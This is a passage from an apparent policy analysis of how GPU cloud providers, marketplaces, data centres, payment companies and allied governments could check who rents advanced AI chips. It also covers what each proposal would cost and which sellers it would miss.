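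Competition can also deter corporate misconduct, according to a study described in *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies facing more competition tended to spend more on safety, had lower injury rates, and more often linked executives' pay to social and environmental goals.

These results are compatible with the garage study if the effect of competition depends on who the misconduct harms. Workers can leave a dangerous factory and buyers can avoid a company that cheats them, so a company with strong rivals risks losing them if it treats them badly. But the driver of a polluting car benefits from a dishonest emissions test, while the pollution harms other people. Poor customer checks at a GPU cloud are closer to the dishonest test, since the likely victims are outsiders. Honest customers can sometimes suffer too, because other companies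 may block the internet addresses of a cloud that accepts many hackers.

### What is known about GPU clouds

Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on GPU clouds, with researchers posing as suspicious renters and recording what each company asks for, though it would be fairly cheap to run. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 instead comes from government action against a few companies, which can't show how common weak checks are.

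The Megaspeed investigation concerns suspected diversion of the chips themselves, so even a conviction would reveal little about how carefully GPU clouds check renters.

The evidence about ordinary cloud servers is clearer. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a company in the Philippines that bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to people running investment scams. Americans had reported losses of more than $200 million linked to sites it supported. Its suppliers included some of the largest clouds, which had plenty of money for compliance and faced no obvious threat from cheaper rivals, but the scammers dealt with Funnull rather than with them. Similarly, Microsoft paid about $3 million in 2023 over software and services that had reached sanctioned customers, often through resellers that had not told Microsoft who the customers were.

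Some hosting companies, known as "bulletproof" hosts, promise to ignore complaints about hacking and other abuse. In 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russian ones, Zservers and Aeza Group. Bulletproof hosting is a specialised service that generally costs more than ordinary hosting, so it isn't evidence that cheap servers lead to weak checks. But some renters will pay for a host that leaves them alone, and a GPU owner with empty machines might be tempted to serve them.

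Large operators delayed or cancelled contracts after the November export rule, which is evidence that they respond to penalties. But they were giving up tenants during a shortage, when many of them could hope to find others. Complying would be harder in a year when no other customers wanted the chips.

Security failures at GPU clouds are not evidence for or against the idea that price competition weakens customer checks. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's container software that could let a malicious customer take control of a shared machine. A neocloud that was slow to fix the flaw might still have checked every customer's passport. Excellent security doesn't show that a company checks its customers either, since it might accept anyone with a working card. Poor security may suggest that a company is careless in general, but finding out whether its customer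 checks are also lax would require looking at its customer files.

### What would keep sellers checking

Neoclouds depend on Nvidia for their next generation of chips. During a shortage, Nvidia could put a company it distrusts at the back of the queue, which gives neoclouds a good reason to avoid customers who could embarrass them. This threat would be much weaker in a glut, because a company that can't rent out the GPUs it has won't urgently need more, and it could buy used ones anyway. Nvidia would also have unsold chips and less reason to turn buyers away.

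Nvidia can also help by supporting a neocloud's income. In September 2025 it agreed that, until April 2032, it would buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others. The deal was initially worth $6.3 billion. A company with a guaranteed buyer has less need to accept doubtful customers, but small resellers are unlikely to get such an offer.

Lenders usually require borrowers to obey sanctions and other laws, and may be able to demand repayment after a breach. They suspended loans for data centres in Southeast Asia after the November rule, which shows how quickly they can react. In a slump, a lender might watch a struggling borrower more closely, but it would also want the borrower to keep earning, because demanding repayment would leave it owning GPUs that were losing value. These loan terms also mostly concern whether the business is legal, so a lender has little reason to insist on passport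 checks that no law requires.

Large tenants affect customer checks mostly by taking up capacity, which leaves the provider with fewer other customers to check. Microsoft, which is easy to identify, provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. If a tenant of that size left, the provider might have to replace it with hundreds of unfamiliar companies when it could least afford to lose business. A large tenant's contract may also set security standards, but these usually protect the tenant's own data and don't require the provider to investigate its other customers.

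Export penalties don't depend on the state of the market, so they should deter sellers better in a slump than the threat of losing Nvidia's favour. They can also be large. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay more than $140 million for selling about $45 million of products to a Chinese military university. A fine of three times the sale would be $1.5 million for the $500,000 customer in the comparison above. Checking would then pay even in a glut if the chance of a fine were above about one in 34. But a seller far below the November threshold has little to fear from that rule.

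Companies with a reputation to lose have a reason to keep checking customers. A listed cloud company caught renting to a foreign military could lose customers, investors and government contracts. A new reseller has less to lose because it can close and reopen under another name. The garage study is consistent with this, since new businesses responded most strongly to competition.

### Close to insolvency

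These pressures are weakest at a company that is about to fail. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what they have put in, so once the company has little value left, a large fine falls mostly on its creditors. Gao and colleagues based their model of banks on this limit.

Suppose a GPU cloud could earn an extra $2 million by dropping its customer checks but would face a 10% chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $3 million, so a financially healthy company should keep checking. The table shows the expected value to shareholders, in millions of dollars, for companies that start with different amounts left after paying their debts.

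| Left after debts | Value if it keeps checking | Value if it drops checks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 50 | 49 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.9 |

In this example, any company with less than $18 million left has a financial incentive to drop the checks. The last company already owes more than it owns, and the extra $2 million might rescue it. If it is fined, its shareholders are no worse off than if it had failed without a fine. A larger fine would not change this company's incentive, but a higher chance of being caught would.

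The calculation leaves out the managers, whom limited liability doesn't protect from prison. The 2024 proposal would allow prison sentences for wilful violations, which should deter a manager from knowingly accepting a sanctioned customer. The threat would do less to stop the manager from dismissing the two people who trace customers' owners, since cutting staff at a company that is losing money looks like an ordinary business decision.

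Price competition could weaken customer checks at large companies as well as small ones. Gao and colleagues found the link between low profits and suspicious-activity reports mainly among the largest banks. Large banks nearing trouble often have time to change their behaviour before they fail, and the same could be true of a large, heavily indebted neocloud whose GPU rental income no longer covers its interest payments.

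If a provider enters bankruptcy, a court and the creditors supervise it, and whoever runs it still has to obey the law. The months before bankruptcy are probably more dangerous, because the managers are still in charge and are tempted to accept any paying customer. Even if a provider checked every customer properly, after it fails there may be nobody left to find the records and give them to investigators.

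## Proposals for closing the gap and what they would cost

A government could put the duty to check GPU renters on the cloud company, the marketplace, the chip's owner, the data centre or whoever handles the payment. Each knows different things about a rental, so the choice largely determines which sellers a rule would reach.

### Checks on the largest customers

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would use its billing records to keep a running total of the operations each customer could have performed. It would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of a threshold, and would have to cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing a full check.

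That check would go further than the one in BIS's 2024 proposal. A company would give its tax number and list its directors and board members. Its owners and key staff would give their home addresses, nationalities and identification numbers. The company would also describe in broad terms how it planned to use the computing power and, where relevant, say who was subletting it. The provider would report "high-risk" customers to the government. Signs of high risk might include links to a blacklisted company, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.

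In a submission to BIS that December, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the executive order that President Trump later revoked. They calculated that reaching it in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. That would cost about $350 million at the $5 per GPU-hour they assumed, or about $207 million at November 2026's price of $2.95.

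Almost nothing a marketplace sells comes near the threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth as many operations. A customer renting 758 H100s, roughly the number at which the November export rule applies, would need more than ten years to reach the threshold.

Egan and Heim deliberately left out smaller customers because they thought monitoring every AI project would burden the industry and give the government more information than it could use. They wanted other safeguards to deal with dangerous small models, and they also left out the computing used to run finished models. This narrower scheme would be cheap, since even a $10,000 investigation would add only about 0.005% to a $207 million bill.

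### Adding up rentals from several sellers

A customer could avoid the check by splitting a project equally among ten providers. Each would see only 10% of the threshold, too little to trigger even the first warning. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology noted that thresholds might therefore have to be ten times lower. That would subject many more legitimate customers to the check.

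The alternative is to add up what each customer rents across providers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information, but competitors who exchange customer lists may break US antitrust law. The antitrust authorities have said that companies can properly share information about hacking threats, and Egan and Heim wanted similar guidance on sharing information about cloud customers.

Providers could also compare customer lists using private set intersection, a joint computation that reveals only the names on both lists. Heim and Egan suggested this for customers approaching the threshold. But a customer who split a project among ten providers would be well below the threshold at each, so the lists would have to include much smaller customers. The technique would also miss a customer who used a different company name with each provider, unless the lists included beneficial owners.

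Egan and Heim expected a new US register of company owners to make ownership information easier to obtain. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register, so providers would have to do more of the tracing themselves.

Heim and Egan's simplest suggestion was for providers to tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing power customers in each region had contracted for. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country might prompt officials to look more closely, although the reports would not identify anyone. The reporting would work better if it included marketplaces, since a customer trying to stay unnoticed might go there first.

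### Duties on marketplaces

A marketplace is the obvious place to check renters who never deal with a large cloud, because it handles their accounts and payments. A law could explicitly require whoever opens a customer's account and takes their payment to verify that customer. This would settle whether "offers" in the 2024 proposal covers marketplaces, and hosts would not have to run their own checks.

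Since June 2023, the US INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces to verify the identity of anyone who sells at least 200 new or unused consumer products through them in a year for a total of at least $5,000. The act does not cover GPU rental, and it requires checks on sellers rather than buyers. But it is a precedent for making platforms responsible for identity checks while exempting people who sell very little.

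The cost to a marketplace would depend on how small a customer it had to check. If it keeps 25% of the rent, a $39 check uses up its fee on $156 of rentals, or about 53 hours on one H100. An automated comparison of a passport and a photo, at $1.50, uses up its fee on two hours. A marketplace might run the cheaper check on everyone, or wait to check customers until they have spent $1,000. Waiting would let an unidentified renter use eight H100s for about 42 hours, which is too short for most harmful uses but long enough for some hacking.

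A know-your-customer duty on platforms would work for Vast.ai, Runpod and the website through which most of Akash's card users rent. It would miss renters who send orders directly to Akash's blockchain, use a foreign marketplace that the law doesn't cover, or sublet privately from another customer. People could also pay somebody with a clean record to open an account for them. The platform might notice logins from an unexpected country, but a careful renter could disguise their location.

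### Keeping track of the chips

A government could track who owns each chip and where it is, instead of checking renters. CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2025 that BIS require notification whenever a controlled AI chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, which would in effect mean keeping a register.

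A register would be especially useful in a glut, when failing cloud companies might sell their GPUs to many small hosts. An investigator with a server's serial number could find its current owner without tracing every sale. But the register would not name the renter, and small owners could ignore it unless BIS had a way to notice unregistered chips.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method for checking where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because nothing travels faster than light. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip in Beijing could not pass as one in Kuala Lumpur.

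The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make such checks, or an alternative, compulsory for chips sent abroad. The draft allows inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as also requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

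In early December 2026, the act was close to becoming law. It is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan on 3 December. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

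A House committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text would give Commerce a year to require a security mechanism on chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The original deadline was 180 days. Rehman criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Surprise visits would fix this, and Commerce could require them when it writes the rules.

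Estimates of the cost of location verification are low. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, puts the software at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET calls the overall cost feasible but "non-trivial". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it.

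Inspections can be cheap if the chips are in large buildings. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 each. The estimate assumes that inspectors go more often to sites with more chips.

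If the same million chips were in eight-chip servers at separate addresses, inspectors would have 125,000 places to visit. They would need to make about 237,500 visits a year to have a 95% chance of reaching any given address within six months. At $3,000 each, those visits would cost about $700 million a year. A visit to a spare room should cost less than one to a data centre, but the total would still be far higher, so remote checks are the only affordable kind for scattered chips.

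CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found that remote checks usually detected more diverted chips per dollar than inspections did, and never fewer (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). They still wanted inspectors to follow up suspicious results, because the remote method has serious limitations. Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group put the precision of early versions at a few hundred miles. That may be too coarse to distinguish a chip in Hanoi, about 100 miles from the Chinese border, from one in China.

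Location checks might also make chips less secure, because they would rely on the same protected part of the chip as confidential computing. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that connecting this part to a tracking network would give hackers a new way in. If that happened, customers of small, unknown hosts might suffer most, because they have the greatest need for confidential computing.

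A location check does not establish who is using the chip, which is its main limitation for cloud KYC. A server in Malaysia would pass every test while a Chinese company used it over the internet. The House committee's text also covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not affect an American host who rents out chips at home to strangers.

### Duties on data centres

Many GPU owners rent space and power in somebody else's data centre, a service called colocation. The data centre's operator knows the tenant's name, who has entered the building and how much electricity the machines use. According to *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, data centres are already expected to carry out risk-based checks under export controls. The November rule can require data centre owners or operators to get a licence, but only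 for large rentals to restricted companies.

A wider rule might require a colocation company to record who owns the machines and whether the tenant rents them to others. The company could use power consumption to decide which tenants to check more closely. At 1.275 kilowatts per GPU, 758 H100s use about one megawatt. Ordinary servers can use that much too, so the company would still have to ask what the machines were. At the average US rent described earlier, a one-megawatt tenant pays about $2.2 million a year. Spending $1,180 to trace the tenant's owners would equal about 0.05% of that rent.

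The Institute for Security and Technology's working group considered a stronger version for data centres abroad. The United States could attach conditions to exports of the most advanced chips, such as screened users, approved locations and auditable records. Members thought this "quite doable". They expected more legal difficulty with foreigners using chips inside the United States, because there is no export to attach conditions to.

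These data-centre duties would reach neoclouds, Runpod's Secure Cloud partners and Vast.ai's certified data centres, but not hosts who keep machines at home. If low rents pushed more GPUs into homes and increased the number of small hosts, the duties would cover a smaller share of the market.

A colocation company also has no direct relationship with the people who use its tenants' machines. It can disconnect a tenant, but this would cut off every customer on those servers. The rule would therefore work best if the tenant had to check renters and the colocation company only had to check that the tenant was doing so.

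### Duties on payment companies and exchanges

A bank that issues a company's card can see its payments to ten different GPU clouds, while each cloud sees only the payments it receives. The bank could therefore notice a project that the company had split among several providers. US banks already have to report suspicious transactions, so the government could give them a list of warning signs to look for in payments for computing.

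Nobody appears to have worked out such a duty in detail. Card payments to a GPU cloud may look much like payments for ordinary web hosting, and the bank doesn't know which chips the customer rented. Banks might therefore report large numbers of harmless start-ups that use several clouds, which would invade those customers' privacy and waste investigators' time.

Card companies could instead require marketplaces to check renters as a condition of accepting cards. Mastercard did something similar in 2021, when it required banks that process payments for adult websites to certify that the sites verified the identities of people who uploaded or appeared in content. This can work quickly because most websites depend on card payments. It also gives private companies much power over lawful businesses, which often have no proper way to appeal.

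A rule for token networks could apply to cryptocurrency exchanges, where people convert tokens into ordinary money. The large US exchanges must already identify their customers. They could also ask why a customer was sending large sums to a compute network, or refuse to list the token of a network whose websites did no checks. Refusing to list a token would affect hosts, because they need to convert their earnings into ordinary money to pay for electricity.

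A renter can buy tokens on an exchange, move them to a private wallet and spend them later from a second wallet. The exchange would see the first transfer but perhaps nothing after it. A rule for exchanges would probably give investigators more information about hosts, who sell tokens repeatedly, than about a renter who needs GPUs once. A bank transfer to a small reseller would be easier to trace if the bank knew what the reseller sold.

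### Shared rules among allied countries

Strict rules in one country give sellers and customers a reason to move. Heim and Egan warned that US companies might escape such rules by transferring overseas data centres to foreign owners. They thought data-protection laws and the need for fast connections would limit this at first, but not in the long run.

Egan and Heim therefore wanted the United States to agree on similar checks with other countries, starting with those that have many data centres, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore. They proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF sets common standards, which its members carry out through their own laws. It also lists countries with weak controls, so that banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

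An equivalent list for computing could affect marketplaces that no US rule reaches directly. If a country refused to make its GPU sellers check customers, members could restrict exports of new chips to it. Egan and Heim preferred to rely on goodwill and keep this threat in reserve. The threat would be weaker during a glut, because a country might already have more GPUs than it could rent out.

The choice of member countries would matter a great deal. Heim and Egan's list of countries to approach first did not include Malaysia or Indonesia, where Chinese companies rent many of their chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, also identifies shipments through Southeast Asia as one way restricted chips reach China. The Malaysian and Indonesian governments want data-centre investment, so they would probably expect something in return for turning customers away, such as reliable access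 to new chips.

Countries don't always follow the standards they sign up to. The United States was a founding member of FATF, yet almost none of the US company-formation agents in the shell-company experiment asked for proper identification.

### Privacy, small firms and lost customers

People can have good reasons to rent a GPU anonymously. A researcher might be testing a powerful company's AI for faults, and a journalist might be analysing leaked documents. If a marketplace collected their passports, a court order or a data breach could reveal who they were. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor.

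Providers would invade privacy more if they also had to detect projects that customers had split up. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that they might need to compare login times, payments and patterns of use across accounts. Most of the people monitored would be lawful users, including academics and start-ups. Egan and Heim's high threshold avoids most of this problem because it exempts almost everyone. A marketplace could reduce the risk by having a specialist company verify documents and keep only the result, but it would then have fewer records to give investigators.

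Compliance would cost small companies more per customer than large ones, as the earlier cost estimates show. Small companies may also get less help with the rules. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that Commerce is emphasising enforcement of export controls and engaging less with industry. A free government service for checking names and company owners would save a small reseller more than it would save a large cloud provider with its own compliance department. Exempting small firms would be simpler, but customers could then avoid the checks by renting from an exempt firm.

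Customers with nothing to hide might also leave US providers. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that uneven rules could move demand to foreign clouds or to American companies' data centres abroad. If renting became too difficult, some companies might buy chips instead, including smuggled ones. US providers would then lose the business, and the government would lose information about who the customers are.

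### Watching customers instead of banning them

This risk was central to Heim and Egan's argument against banning all Chinese customers from renting advanced chips. A cloud company, unlike a chip exporter, can measure a customer's use and cut it off, and they thought a ban would waste that advantage. They expected Chinese companies to rent from less regulated countries or put more effort into building their own chips, and American companies to lose sales.

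One proposal was to stop blacklisted companies from renting computing power above the threshold, while allowing others to continue under observation. If a new generation of models turned out to be dangerous, the government could quickly extend the restrictions. The government was expected to get early warning because the 2023 executive order required American AI companies to report the results of their safety tests.

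Revoking that order removed part of the reason to wait. Heim and Egan also wrote in 2023 that existing models had not yet shown risks serious enough to justify strong restrictions, but those models are now three years old. Their practical point about control still holds for large clouds, though much less for chains of resellers.

### Whether small sellers are worth regulating

Some members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group thought that sensible thresholds would apply mainly to large, expensive clusters. Past US policy was also lenient toward small purchases. Under a rule that the government later abandoned, a licensing exception issued in January 2025 allowed companies in many countries to receive up to 1,700 H100s or their equivalent a year. Together, those chips would have more than twice the processing performance at which the November rule now applies. Rebuilding.tech's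 *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* counts this exception among the major gaps in the controls.

If the goal is to keep frontier AI away from Chinese companies, there is a good case for ignoring small sellers. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is more than 1,000 times the number of data-centre GPUs that Vast.ai appeared to be offering on 14 November 2026. An extra inspector would probably achieve more by looking for smuggled chips than by visiting sellers with eight H100s.

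The same argument doesn't work for hacking, which may need only one server, or for small models that could help someone make a biological weapon. These uses justify a cheap identity check, such as the light checks Egan and Heim proposed for all cloud customers, even where a full investigation would be excessive. If most marketplaces ran these checks, the government would not need to pursue every host.

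### Which sellers each proposal would reach

The table assumes that each proposal became law and that officials enforced it reasonably well.

| Proposal | Sellers it would reach | What it would mostly miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checks above 10²⁶ operations | Hyperscalers and the largest neoclouds | Marketplaces, small resellers and token networks |
| Duty on platforms | Marketplaces and token networks' main websites | Private sublets and direct use of a blockchain |
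| Chip register and location checks | Chip owners abroad, including small hosts | The identity of renters, and chips in the United States |
| Duty on data centres | Neoclouds and professional hosts | Hosts at home |
| Duty on payment companies and exchanges | Resellers and marketplaces that take cards, and hosts who sell tokens | Renters who already hold cryptocurrency |
| Shared rules among allies | Foreign clouds and marketplaces in member countries | Sellers in countries that stay out |

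None of these proposals would work well against a start-up that quietly sublets GPUs it reserved during the shortage. Its supplier has already checked it, no marketplace is involved, and the machines never move. The most direct remedy would be to make suppliers require their tenants to name anyone they sublet to. The cost should be modest, since GMI Cloud already collects end customers' names from resellers that want its discount. But a tenant that didn't want to lose the sale could avoid telling its supplier.
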